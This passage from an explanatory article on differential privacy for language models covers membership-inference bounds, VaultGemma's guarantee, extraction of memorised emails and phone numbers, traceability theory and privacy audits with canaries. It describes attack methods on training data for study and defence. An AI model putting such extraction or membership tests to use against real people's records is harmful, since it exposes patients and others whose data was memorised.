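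Apart from δ, the same limit applies to a flag, which can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. If one in a hundred of the data broker's candidates is a member, at most 7% of the broker's flags can be right at ε = 2, whatever the test. At ε = 8 the figure is 97%. Even at ε = 2, someone who starts with good background knowledge can end up fairly sure. The former patient who already thought it 50% likely that the hospital had used his note could go up to 88%.

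The two inequalities also cap the AUC. With δ close to zero, the cap is e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 0.525 at ε = 0.1, 0.88 at ε = 2 and 0.9997 at ε = 8.

### The Gaussian version

These limits are looser than the protection DP-SGD actually gives, because a single pair (ε, δ) describes the effect of bell-curve noise poorly. Dong and colleagues proposed a better description with one parameter, μ. Training is μ-Gaussian differentially private if finding out whether a note was in the data is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single number was drawn from. One curve is centred on 0 and the other on μ, and both have a standard deviation of 1.

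This picture applies directly to a single step of DP-SGD. With C = 1 and σ = 4, the Fabry note shifts the noisy sum by at most 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4, so μ is 0.25. Over several steps, the total μ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. If the note were in all 10,000 batches, the total would be 0.25 × √10,000 = 25, and an outsider who saw every update would almost certainly detect it. With 1% sampling, the note is in only about 100 batches. If the outsider knew which ones, μ would be 0.25 × √100 = 2.5. Not knowing them makes the test much harder still, which is how Abadi and colleagues arrive at an ε as low as 1.26.

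*Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives a formula for the smallest share of members that a test must miss. Rearranged, the formula limits the true-positive rate to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For μ = 0.5 and a 1% false-positive rate, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. Adding 0.5 gives −1.83, and Φ(−1.83) is 3.4%, so the test can correctly identify at most 3.4% of members.

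The next table compares the two limits. The last column uses the Gaussian guarantee that corresponds to each ε with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Guarantee | False-positive rate | Most members caught, from ε and δ | Most members caught, from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2 (μ ≈ 0.5) | 1% | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| ε = 2 (μ ≈ 0.5) | 0.01% | 0.075% | 0.065% |
| ε = 8 (μ ≈ 1.67) | 1% | 99.97% | 25% |
| ε = 8 (μ ≈ 1.67) | 0.01% | 30% | 2.0% |

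An ε of 8 looks almost worthless in the third column and fairly useful in the fourth. Dong and colleagues proved that the combined guarantee of many small noisy steps approaches the Gaussian form, so the fourth column is often more accurate for long training runs. But a hospital that publishes only "ε = 8" has guaranteed only the protection shown in the third column.

### What counts as one record

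In a table of cholesterol levels, each record is a row for one patient, but text has no such rows. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2022), in *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing*, point out that a "database" of text could be a collection of documents, each tied to a person, or a single document made up of words, and that the definition of differential privacy doesn't specify which to use. What counts as one record is called the unit of privacy, and this choice matters as much as ε.

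In practice, engineers often define a record as whatever their training program processes as one example. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, joined all the texts in each dataset and cut the result into 256-token chunks, counting each chunk as one record. If the Fabry note is 1,500 tokens long, it spans at least six records.

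A guarantee for one record implies a weaker one for a group of records. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula, in which a group of k records has a guarantee with ε multiplied by k and δ multiplied by (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). With ε = 2 per chunk, the six chunks of the Fabry note together have an ε of 12. If the woman has five notes of this length, her ε is 60, which is too large to give any useful limit in practice.

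A hospital can apply differential privacy to each patient rather than each chunk of text, because it knows which notes belong to which patient and can clip each patient's total contribution. Someone who trains on web pages usually can't tell which pages concern the same person. Even a patient-level guarantee doesn't cover what other patients' notes reveal about someone. Fabry disease is inherited, for example, so a doctor may write "sister has Fabry disease" in a man's note, and that note counts only as his.

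### VaultGemma

When Google released the one-billion-parameter VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open language model trained privately from the start, rather than only fine-tuned privately. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), Google used the same 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text as for its earlier Gemma 2 models, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens. DP-SGD ran for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per step and noise of 0.61 times the clipping limit.

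That is much less noise than in Abadi and colleagues' example. In a step that included a given sequence, μ would be 1/0.61, or about 1.6. But 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence had only about one chance in 25,000 of entering any particular step, and entered about four steps over the whole run. Nearly all the protection comes from outsiders not knowing which steps those were.

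The resulting guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence. It does not cover a whole document, since the program split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. Google also sampled documents from better sources more often, so a document could enter the mixture up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three. The guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate record.

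The group formula shows what this costs. The last column gives the most that a test with a false-positive rate of 0.01% could catch.

| Copies of a sequence | ε for all copies together | Most members caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 4% |
| 4 | 8 | 30% |
| 7 | 14 | practically no limit |

For seven copies, δ also rises, from 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The formula again gives a meaningful limit only for tests with extremely low false-positive rates. A test that wrongly flags one non-member in ten million could catch at most 12% of members. The formula assumes the worst about how the copies combine, and a calculation specific to DP-SGD would give a tighter limit, but the protection would still be much weaker than for one copy. At VaultGemma's very small δ, an ε of 2 corresponds to a μ of about 0.33. In the Gaussian version, k copies multiply μ by k, so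 seven copies have a μ of about 2.3, and a test with a false-positive rate of 0.01% could catch about 8% of members.

Google then tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. It found no exact matches and none that differed in up to 10% of the tokens. Every Gemma model without differential privacy had memorised a detectable share.

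But a uniform sample of a huge collection contains few heavily repeated texts, which the guarantee protects least. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi therefore tested 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word. Gemma 2, with two billion parameters and no differential privacy, completed 10.9%, and Llama 3.2, which is about the same size as VaultGemma, completed 10.7%. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's share rose to 9.8%. Without access to Google's training data, Diwan and colleagues couldn't confirm that it contained these passages. Some of the matches, however, were strings that no model could guess, such as the second half of a long hash code. Google's guarantee never covered text that appears in many sequences, so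 the result doesn't contradict it.

Privacy also cost VaultGemma a lot of ability. These are its scores, in percent, next to those of a newer Gemma model of the same size and of GPT-2:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
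| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma's performance as roughly that of ordinary models from five years earlier. Part of the gap to Gemma 3 may come from the training recipe, since VaultGemma used the older one from Gemma 2. The gap is largest for trivia, where the answers are often facts that few documents mention, which the noise is meant to hide. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of correct statements in longer texts that the models wrote. On artificial intelligence, VaultGemma averaged 43%, against 52% for Gemma 3 and 28% for GPT-2. On science, VaultGemma and GPT-2 both averaged about 39%, against 50% for Gemma 3.

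### Facts that reach the model by another route

According to Sinha and McKenna (2025) in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence. If many sequences contain information about the fact, the model can generally supply it. They add that protecting each user would be better where the data clearly belong to particular users.

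In a hospital, the second case is common. A consultant's mobile number might appear at the foot of 50 patients' notes. With ε = 5 per note, the group formula gives an ε of 250 for the number, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Protection in practice may be much better. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each between 1 and 50 times, into the data used to fine-tune four models of one or two billion parameters with LoRA. They then prompted the models with the text that came before each address or number.

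After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 completed 16% of the values that had appeared 5 times, 64% of those that had appeared 10 times and 95% of those that had appeared 20 times. Clipping without noise delayed this but did not prevent it, and at 50 repetitions Llama 3.2 completed every value. At 50 repetitions, Gemma 3 completed more values with clipping (83%) than without it (62%). With full DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the models completed a single value in 9,600 attempts, and sampling ten answers per prompt did not change this. Smaller checks at ε = 3 and ε = 8 also found no completed values.

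So DP-SGD hid repeated secrets that its guarantee did not cover, but there are two reasons not to rely on this. First, Noor and colleagues tried only simple prompts, and a more determined attacker might do better. Second, the private models had learned much less, which in itself reduces leakage. When asked whether one sentence follows from another, a task with three possible answers, Llama 3.2's accuracy dropped from 79% to 47%, and VaultGemma's dropped from 54% to 32%, which is no better than guessing. Still, Llama 3.2 could pick out personal details from a text in front of it fairly well (its score fell from 0.99 to 0.79), so it had not just stopped producing them. Noor and colleagues also used the same batch size and learning rate for all the training methods. Private training usually needs much larger batches, so the models might have lost less accuracy with better settings.

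As with the smoker who never took part in the study, a model can reveal something about a patient that it learned entirely from other people. If a neighbour who knows about the woman's infusions asks which diseases doctors treat that way, the model names Fabry disease among a few others, whether or not her note was in the training data. Differential privacy therefore permits the answer at any ε. Klymenko and colleagues explain that the guarantee gives each contributor plausible deniability but does not stop inferences. Nobody can show that the answer came from her note, but that is little comfort to the woman, who wanted to keep her diagnosis from the neighbour.

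Most private projects start from a public model and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, so the guarantee does not cover what the public model learned before. If that model has already memorised a post that the woman wrote in a patients' forum, private fine-tuning on the hospital's notes does not remove it. Marek and colleagues tested this with Pythia, using 505 passages that a larger Pythia model had reproduced in an earlier study. After private fine-tuning, the model could usually still reproduce more than 460 of them. The exception was prefix tuning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a short block of numbers placed before every input. At ε = 0.1, it reduced the number to about 430.

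Private pre-training doesn't protect data added later either. In an experiment by Noor and colleagues, VaultGemma was the most resistant of the four models after ordinary fine-tuning, but it still completed 46% of the values that had appeared 50 times.

### When the outsider already knows the note is there

Suppose the hospital announces that it trained its model on every discharge note from 2023. Membership is then public, but the content of each note is still secret. An outsider who knows that a man was a patient that year might want to know whether his note records a positive HIV test. The two datasets to compare now both contain a note about him, with a positive result in one and a negative result in the other, rather than differing in whether his note is included.

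The adjacency relation is the rule for which datasets count as neighbours. Pradhan and colleagues show that the choice of relation matters. Under the usual add/remove relation, a neighbouring dataset has one record more or one record fewer. Under the substitute relation, one record takes the place of another. Replacing a record is the same as removing one and adding one, so a guarantee of ε under add/remove gives at most 2ε under substitution. In DP-SGD, for example, removing a note changes the sum of gradients by at most C, but swapping two versions of the note can change it by up to 2C if their gradients point in opposite directions, and the noise stays the same. If ε = 2 under add/remove, a membership test with 1% false positives can catch at most 7.4% of members, while the limit for a test of what the note said is 55% at the same false positive rate.

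Most software for private training, including the widely used library Opacus, reports the ε for adding or removing a record. To test whether the difference between this ε and the one for replacing a record shows up in real models, Pradhan and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on 500 pictures, 2,500 times. Half of the runs included a target record, and the other half included a replacement designed to pull the model in the opposite direction. They estimated a lower bound on ε from how well they could tell the two groups of models apart. The estimate exceeded the add/remove ε but stayed within the ε calculated for replacement. The same happened when they trained a classifier on 5,000 sentences from film reviews.

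These were near worst-case records, and the effect weakened when each batch contained a smaller share of the data. When Pradhan and colleagues trained a small network from scratch, leakage from altered records no longer exceeded the add/remove ε, although leakage from artificial gradients inserted directly into the training still did. A typical clinical note probably leaks much less than this. But if a hospital's patients are known and it is concerned about what their notes say, it should calculate ε for replacement. VaultGemma's accounting replaces a record with an empty one, which Pradhan and colleagues treat as equivalent in meaning to add/remove. Its ε of 2 therefore limits what can be learned about whether Google used a sequence, and the general limit for what the sequence said is an ε of 4.

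### Leakage measured after private fine-tuning

Marek and colleagues ran the broadest test so far of what private fine-tuning achieves in practice. They fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Pythia model on six datasets with four methods. Some datasets resembled Pythia's pre-training data (books, computer code and emails), and others did not (chat dialogues and German Wikipedia). One attack on the models was RMIA, using a single reference model fine-tuned on a different part of the same dataset. The other compared the fine-tuned model's loss on a text with that of the original Pythia. The table gives the average AUCs.

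| Attack | Fine-tuning data | No protection | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMIA | Similar to pre-training | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| RMIA | Different | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Comparison with original model | Similar to pre-training | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Comparison with original model | Different | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Without protection, both attacks are nearly perfect. With private training at ε = 8, the simple comparison does little better than guessing, but RMIA still does well. Marek and colleagues conclude that private fine-tuning leaks more when the fine-tuning data resemble the pre-training data, and that LoRA is generally the safest method. They recommend an ε below 0.1 for hospitals and others with sensitive text.

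However, the RMIA results at ε = 0.1 can't come from detecting single chunks. At this ε, no test of whether one chunk was in the training data can have an average AUC above about 0.525, but the reported averages are 0.61 and 0.64. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters on book text, RMIA's AUC was 0.75 at ε = 8 and 0.77 at ε = 0.1. If the attack were detecting single chunks, making ε eighty times smaller should have weakened it.

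Some of the signal must come from somewhere else. One source may be the reference model, which had trained on another part of the same data and might have carried a trace of the texts that served as non-members. Whole books may also have fallen on one side of the split. Hundreds of chunks from one novel share the same characters and places, and a guarantee for one chunk doesn't cover what they have in common. If so, the attack found a leak about the book rather than the chunk, and a hospital would have more reason to protect all of a patient's records together than to push ε below 0.1. Either way, the table is weak evidence about which data and which methods are riskiest. The simple comparison, which stays within the limit, shows somewhat more leakage for data that resemble the pre-training text (0.55 against 0.51 at ε = 8).

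To test extraction, Marek and colleagues put random prefixes in front of 1% of the training texts and checked how highly the model ranked each one among 256 prefixes it had never seen. They express the rank as an exposure score, which would be about 8 if the model always ranked the real prefix first and would average 1.44 if it had memorised nothing. At ε = 0.1 the score was about 1.44.

Two models with the same ε guarantee can also leak different amounts. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) showed this for fine-tuned language models, where measured leakage depended on settings such as the number of steps and the learning rate. At a fixed ε, the settings that gave the most accurate model often leaked more. A hospital that tries twenty training recipes at ε = 8 and keeps the most accurate model may therefore end up with one of the leakier ones.

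## Whether an accurate model must be traceable

Private training made VaultGemma less accurate, and it did the same to many of the privately fine-tuned models. Better training methods might one day prevent this loss, but a model may also be unable to predict well unless it keeps some trace of the records it learned from. Theorists have settled this question for a few simple kinds of learning, and the answer depends on the kind.

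### What counts as a trace

Voitovych and colleagues give their IN-or-OUT test a precise definition. The tracer computes a score from the model and the record, and outputs IN if the score reaches a cutoff. A training procedure that learns from n records is (ξ, m)-traceable if some tracer meets two conditions:

- For a new record from the same population, it outputs IN with a probability of at most ξ.
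- Among the n training records, it outputs IN for at least m on average.

ξ limits the false-positive rate, and m/n is the true-positive rate. If a hospital's training procedure is (0.001, 5,000)-traceable on 100,000 notes, some test identifies 5% of the training notes while wrongly flagging at most one in a thousand notes from outside the training set. The definition allows the tracer's designer to know the training procedure and the patient population exactly.

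Differential privacy rules out useful tracers. At ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, a tracer with ξ = 0.001 catches at most about 110 of the 100,000 notes, while flagging notes at random at that rate would catch 100.

### How averages give people away

Tracing requires only a list of averages, not a complicated model. The 2008 attack on genetic studies assumed that the published averages were exact. Dwork, Smith and colleagues showed in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* (2015) that a simple attack also works on distorted averages.

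Suppose a hospital publishes the averages of d yes/no attributes for a group of 100 patients, counting yes as +1 and no as −1. The attacker knows all the attributes of a target person and of one reference person, picked at random from the same population. The attack has four steps:

1. Multiply each of the target's attributes by the published average for that attribute, and add up the results.
2. Do the same for the reference person.
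3. Subtract the reference person's total from the target's.
4. Output IN if the difference exceeds √(8 × d × ln(1/δ)), where δ is the acceptable false-positive rate.

Assume that each attribute is evenly split in the population. If the target is not in the group, her answers agree with the averages as often as they disagree, and her expected score is zero. If she is in the group, her own answer makes up a hundredth of each average and always pulls it towards her. Each attribute then adds 1/100 to her score on average, so her expected score is d/100. The threshold grows only with the square root of d. For δ = 0.001, ln(1/δ) is 6.9, and the two meet when

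d/100 = √(8 × d × 6.9), which gives d = 8 × 100² × 6.9 ≈ 553,000.

At that point both equal about 5,500, and the attack identifies roughly half of the members. With more attributes it identifies nearly all of them. The proof needs a threshold of only 2√(d × ln(1/δ)), which halves the number of attributes required, to about 276,000.

This threshold is very cautious. With exact averages, an outsider's score in this example would typically differ from zero by only about 105. Dwork and colleagues set the threshold this high so that the limit on false alarms holds whatever numbers the hospital publishes, including noisy ones.

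Noise doesn't remove the member's signal either. The error in each average doesn't depend on the target's answer, so it raises her score on some attributes and lowers it on others. Over many attributes these errors largely cancel, while her small effects of 1/100 add up. The proof requires only that the published numbers have no large systematic error.

Hiding a member requires noise that grows with the number of attributes. One person can shift the list of 553,000 averages by a Euclidean distance of √553,000 / 100, or about 7.4. In the Gaussian version of differential privacy, a guarantee of μ = 1 would therefore require noise with a standard deviation of 7.4 in every average. The true averages lie between −1 and 1, so the published numbers would be useless. Dwork and colleagues show that, in general, a group of n people can support roughly n² accurate averages with strong differential privacy,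 and not many more before tracing becomes possible. Preventing this one attack requires giving up almost as much accuracy as preventing every attack.

The attack fails on some populations. If the hospital already knows the population's averages, it can publish those and ignore its patients' records. If each average can take only one of two values far apart, the hospital can publish the one nearer to its patients' average, and a single patient will almost never change which one that is. Tracing works when the publisher has to learn fine detail from the records. The limit on false alarms also assumes that the attributes are independent. In real medical records they aren't. For example, most people who take insulin also have diabetes. An attacker would therefore have to recalibrate the threshold.

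### From pirated films to private statistics

The proof technique behind these results comes from copy protection. In the 1990s, Boneh and Shaw devised fingerprinting codes for distributors who hide a different string of 0s and 1s in each copy of a film. Several buyers might combine their copies into a pirated one. By comparing copies, they can find the hidden bits that differ and choose either value, but they can't find the bits that all their copies share, so those bits survive. A fingerprinting code is a set of strings chosen so that the surviving bits identify at least one of the pirates.

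Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013) used this in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* to limit how accurate private statistics can be. Suppose each patient's record is one of these strings, and an algorithm publishes the average of every bit to within ±1/3. Wherever all the patients have the same bit, the published average rounds to that bit. The rounded list is therefore a pirated copy that can be traced to a patient using the code, so the algorithm can't be differentially private.

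Fingerprinting codes for n people need about n² bits, so estimating the averages of d attributes both privately and accurately takes data from about √d people. Without privacy, about log d people are enough to estimate the averages of the whole population. For a million attributes, ignoring constants and smaller factors, that is roughly 1,000 people with privacy and 14 without.

### The price of beating private learning

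Voitovych and colleagues extended this reasoning from averages to learning. Their setting is stochastic convex optimisation, and their main result has four premises:

1. The problem is convex. The learner picks a list of d parameters, and the loss on any record is a bowl-shaped function of them, with no separate valleys to get stuck in. Fitting a straight line by least squares is an example. The loss also can't change too abruptly.
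2. The learner does well on every population. Its excess error is the gap between its expected loss on new records and the lowest loss that any parameters could achieve. This gap must be at most α, whatever population the records come from.
3. The learner beats privacy. Its α is smaller than the best error of any differentially private learner by at least a logarithmic factor.
4. The learner is economical. It uses about as few records as an error of α requires, which is on the order of 1/α².

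Under these premises, there is a convex problem on which every such learner leaves a constant fraction of its records traceable. At or above the lowest error that differential privacy allows, differentially private learners leave none traceable.

Under the ordinary distance between parameter lists, the best error from n records is about 1/√n without privacy and 1/√n + √d/(εn) with it. With 10,000 records, a million parameters and ε = 1, these are 0.01 and 0.11. If ξ = 0.001, the theorem applies to errors from 0.01 up to about 0.04, again ignoring constants. A learner with an error of 0.02 leaves at least about 1/0.02² = 2,500 records traceable. It could have reached this error using only 2,500 records, and the other 7,500 would then have left no trace. The fourth premise is therefore needed to guarantee that a constant fraction of the records is traceable.

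In the proof, the learner has to find a population's average using only its records, so parameters that point towards the average must also lean slightly towards each record. The tracer knows the true average and scores each record by this lean. If a new record's score has a standard deviation of about 1, a training record's score averages about √d/(nα), which is 1,000 / (10,000 × 0.02) = 5 here. At an error of α = 0.1, the average would be 1, too small to stand out from chance.

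The theorem guarantees that a hard problem exists, but other problems can be solved to any accuracy without leaving a trace. Suppose a learner has to find the one attribute in a million whose average is slightly above zero. The best learner names the attribute with the highest average in its records. With enough records, it almost always names the right one, whichever patients the records came from. For some other ways of measuring distance, nobody yet knows the lowest error a private learner can achieve, so it remains open whether the boundary falls exactly there.

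### From membership to the records themselves

The result built on *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, in which Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved that a learner with excess error α must reveal on the order of 1/α² bits about its records. Levi and Dagan (2026) went from recognising records to recovering them in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*. If the training records come from a known list of candidates, an outsider can run a membership test on each candidate and keep those it flags.

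This needs a test with very few false positives. For 1,000 training records and a 1% chance of failure, the proof uses a list of 100 million candidates and a false-positive rate of about one in ten billion. Researchers report results for the best-known attacks on language models at a rate of one in a thousand. Levi and Dagan also found a way to avoid searching the list when it is extremely long, but their theorem then requires the number of parameters to grow at least as fast as n⁸, where n is the number of training records. For 100 records, n⁸ is 10¹⁶, far more parameters than any language model has. They stress that theirs is a worst-case result and doesn't show that a particular model is vulnerable.

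*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) constructs a counterpart for any learner that memorises its data. The counterpart has comparable generalisation error and doesn't memorise under any distribution. This result doesn't overturn a theorem about how low the error on new data can go, because generalisation error normally means the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. A model can have a small gap and do badly on both.

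### Where the boundary disappears

Voitovych and colleagues also prove that their dichotomy fails for PAC classification, the standard theory of learning yes/no rules from labelled examples. The complexity of a family of rules is measured by its VC dimension v, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For such a family, some learner needs no more records than the best possible learner, and at most about v × log²(n) of its n records can be traced when the false-positive rate must be very low. This is a tiny fraction of the records when n is large enough.

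A learner can fail differential privacy completely and still expose almost nobody. For example, a learner might fit a rule that flags every patient whose blood level of some substance is above a cutoff. It can place the cutoff at the reading of one patient on the boundary, and all the other readings could change without moving it. The number of traceable records therefore stays constant even with a million patients. Yet no differentially private algorithm can learn such cutoffs when the readings can be any real number, because the guarantee has to protect the patient on the boundary too.

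### From convex problems to language models

The convex theorem's premises don't hold for a language model. Its loss is not convex, and Levi and Dagan list non-convex learning as an open problem. The theorem also concerns models that must work on every population, and the population that makes the problem hard may be artificial. A hospital only needs a model that works on real discharge notes, which may be much easier.

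Model size is the premise that seems to fit best, since language models have enormous numbers of parameters. But the error formula predicts the cost of privacy badly in practice:

- For VaultGemma, the formula puts the extra error from privacy at about a seventh of the ordinary error, before logarithmic factors. Yet the real model performed only like ordinary ones from five years earlier.
- For a billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 100,000 notes with ε = 2, the formula makes the extra error 50 times the ordinary one. But *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) starts from the observation that large pre-trained models can come close to ordinary accuracy after private fine-tuning.

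The 2022 work attributes the fine-tuning result to gradients that lie mostly along a few directions, which makes a billion-parameter model behave as if it had far fewer parameters. VaultGemma's result likely has other causes, such as Google's finite computing budget, whereas the formula allows a private learner unlimited computing power. The convex theorem therefore doesn't show that an accurate language model must be traceable. The measured accuracy losses don't show it either, because they result from differential privacy, which is sufficient to prevent tracing but may not be necessary.

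### Rare cases

An argument about rare cases applies more widely because it doesn't depend on convexity. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers data made up of many small groups, most of them rare. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict diagnoses, and exactly one of its 100,000 notes describes Fabry disease. If about one future patient in 100,000 has the disease, the model gains accuracy by memorizing that note. Another note may be an anomaly that won't recur, perhaps because its diagnosis was mistyped. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize both.

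Feldman measures memorisation of a label as the probability that the model gives the right label after training on all the data, minus the same probability after training without that example. If the model answers "Fabry" for the note 90% of the time when trained with it and 5% of the time when trained without it, the value is 0.85. An outsider could run a membership test by asking for the diagnosis and guessing that the note was in the training data whenever the answer is "Fabry". This test would have a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. With differential privacy at ε = 2, a 5% rate without the note would limit the rate with it to 37%, so the model would usually miss the disease.

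A learner that doesn't fit rare examples can lose a lot of accuracy overall. In Feldman's example, there are 50,000 types of case, the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the learner sees 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible error, and that lowest error is about 15% with ten equally common labels. The extra errors fall mostly on rare groups, which helps explain why private models are often least accurate for small subgroups.

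The argument assumes that the learner can't work out the label from the rest of its data. This is doubtful for Fabry disease, since a public language model was already trained on textbook descriptions of it and the hospital's single note adds little. The assumption is more plausible for something only the hospital knows, such as a local protocol that appears in one note.

Remembering a patient's phone number, unlike remembering a diagnosis, doesn't help a model with other patients. Still, *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) describes long-tailed data on which an accurate learner has to retain even irrelevant details of one-off examples. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) shows that, for several simple classification tasks, an accurate learner must memorise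 less information as the number of examples grows.

### What private training costs in facts

If the argument about rare cases holds for language models, private training should reduce accuracy most on facts that few records contain. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with no training data from after 2020. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on artificial intelligence and 231 on science that were newer than the model. The unit of privacy was a 512-token sequence. They had each version write articles from the titles, and software checked each claim against the real article. The table gives the percentage of correct claims.

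| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning gained 4.8 points on the AI articles, while private training at ε = 16 gained only 0.9. At ε = 8 the model did no better than before training on them. The differences are small, and the one between ordinary training and ε = 16 on these articles is not statistically significant. Human raters found a clearer gap. Among the better AI articles, they judged that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's at ε = 16.

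Private training preserved what GPT-J had learned in pre-training but made it worse at learning new facts. Noise spread the private models' probability over more possible next words, and they produced wrong facts in place of the ones they had failed to learn, rather than leaving them out.

A second experiment measured how often a fact must recur for a model to learn it. The researchers invented facts of the form "the capital of X is Y" and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, the model learned none, even at 60 appearances per pass. The exact numbers probably depend on the small model and the use of only 30 facts, but the pattern matches Feldman's argument. As with the repeated email addresses and phone numbers, the noise hid more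 than the formal guarantee covers.

### How the cost changes with scale

More computation, more data or weaker privacy protection can recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and 18 levels of noise. They used the results to estimate how best to use a given computation, data and privacy budget.

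For the same amount of computation, the best private model is much smaller than the best ordinary one. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. With 10²² operations, an ordinary developer should train about 10 billion parameters on some 170 billion tokens, while a private developer should train about 100 million parameters on some 17 trillion tokens, counting repeats. The extra tokens go into bigger batches, which spread the same noise over more examples.

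With data from 100 million people and a privacy guarantee of ε = 1, the best possible model has about 114 million parameters and needs about 10²⁰ operations. More computation brings almost no improvement, so further progress requires more people or a weaker guarantee. Weakening the guarantee doesn't quickly solve the problem, though. Even at ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against membership tests, the best ratio of tokens to parameters was closer to the one for ε = 1 than to the one for ordinary training.

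McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well with differential privacy would take data from about a billion people, a loose privacy guarantee (ε of about 10) and 10²³ operations. Without that protection, about two billion examples would suit a model of 20 billion parameters. A hospital with 100,000 notes has about a ten-thousandth of the data that the private model needs, so it has to fine-tune a model that others trained. McKenna and colleagues leave the scaling laws for private fine-tuning to future work.

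## Auditing a claimed privacy guarantee

Suppose the hospital trains its model with DP-SGD and announces a guarantee of ε = 2. Nobody can check that number by looking at the model, but a privacy audit can test it experimentally. The mathematics of DP-SGD gives an upper limit on ε, and an audit gives a lower limit. The auditor attacks the training procedure and calculates the smallest ε that could plausibly explain the attack's success. If that value is above 2, the hospital's claim is false.

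### Why a proof needs checking

A privacy proof covers an algorithm on paper, and the program the hospital runs may differ from it. The proof itself can also be wrong. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Sparse Vector Technique, a standard building block for private statistics. A flawed analysis of it led to an algorithm that was less private than claimed.

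A sound algorithm can also fail when it is implemented. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the last digits of a noisy value can reveal the original value. The noise comes from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same seed, so anyone who learns the seed can recreate the noise and subtract it.

Sampling is another weak point. The usual privacy calculation for DP-SGD assumes that the program picks each note for each batch independently at random, but many programs shuffle the data and work through it in order because that is faster. Chua and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Private Are DP-SGD Implementations?* that shuffling can protect records much less than the calculation suggests.

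Audits also help show whether an analysis is as loose as the one that Abadi and colleagues replaced. If an audit's lower bound is close to the proven upper bound, no better proof could reduce ε much. A wide gap is harder to interpret, since either the proof or the attack may be weak.

### Insert, train, guess

Auditors need records whose membership they control, so they make up records, called canaries, and randomly choose which ones to add to the training data. In the direct method, which follows the definition of differential privacy, the auditor trains many models with one canary and many without it, then counts how often a membership test flags the canary in each group. Ignoring δ, ε must be at least the natural logarithm of the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. If the test flags the canary in 30% of the models trained on it and 5% of the others, the lower bound on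 ε is ln(6), or about 1.8, before accounting for sampling error. Measuring these rates takes hundreds or thousands of training runs, which is too expensive for a large language model.

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the many runs with many canaries in a single run:

1. The auditor writes a set of canaries and flips a fair coin for each. Heads puts the canary in the training data, and tails leaves it out.
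2. The hospital trains one model on its real notes and the included canaries.
3. The auditor gives each canary a score, such as how far the model's loss on it fell during training.
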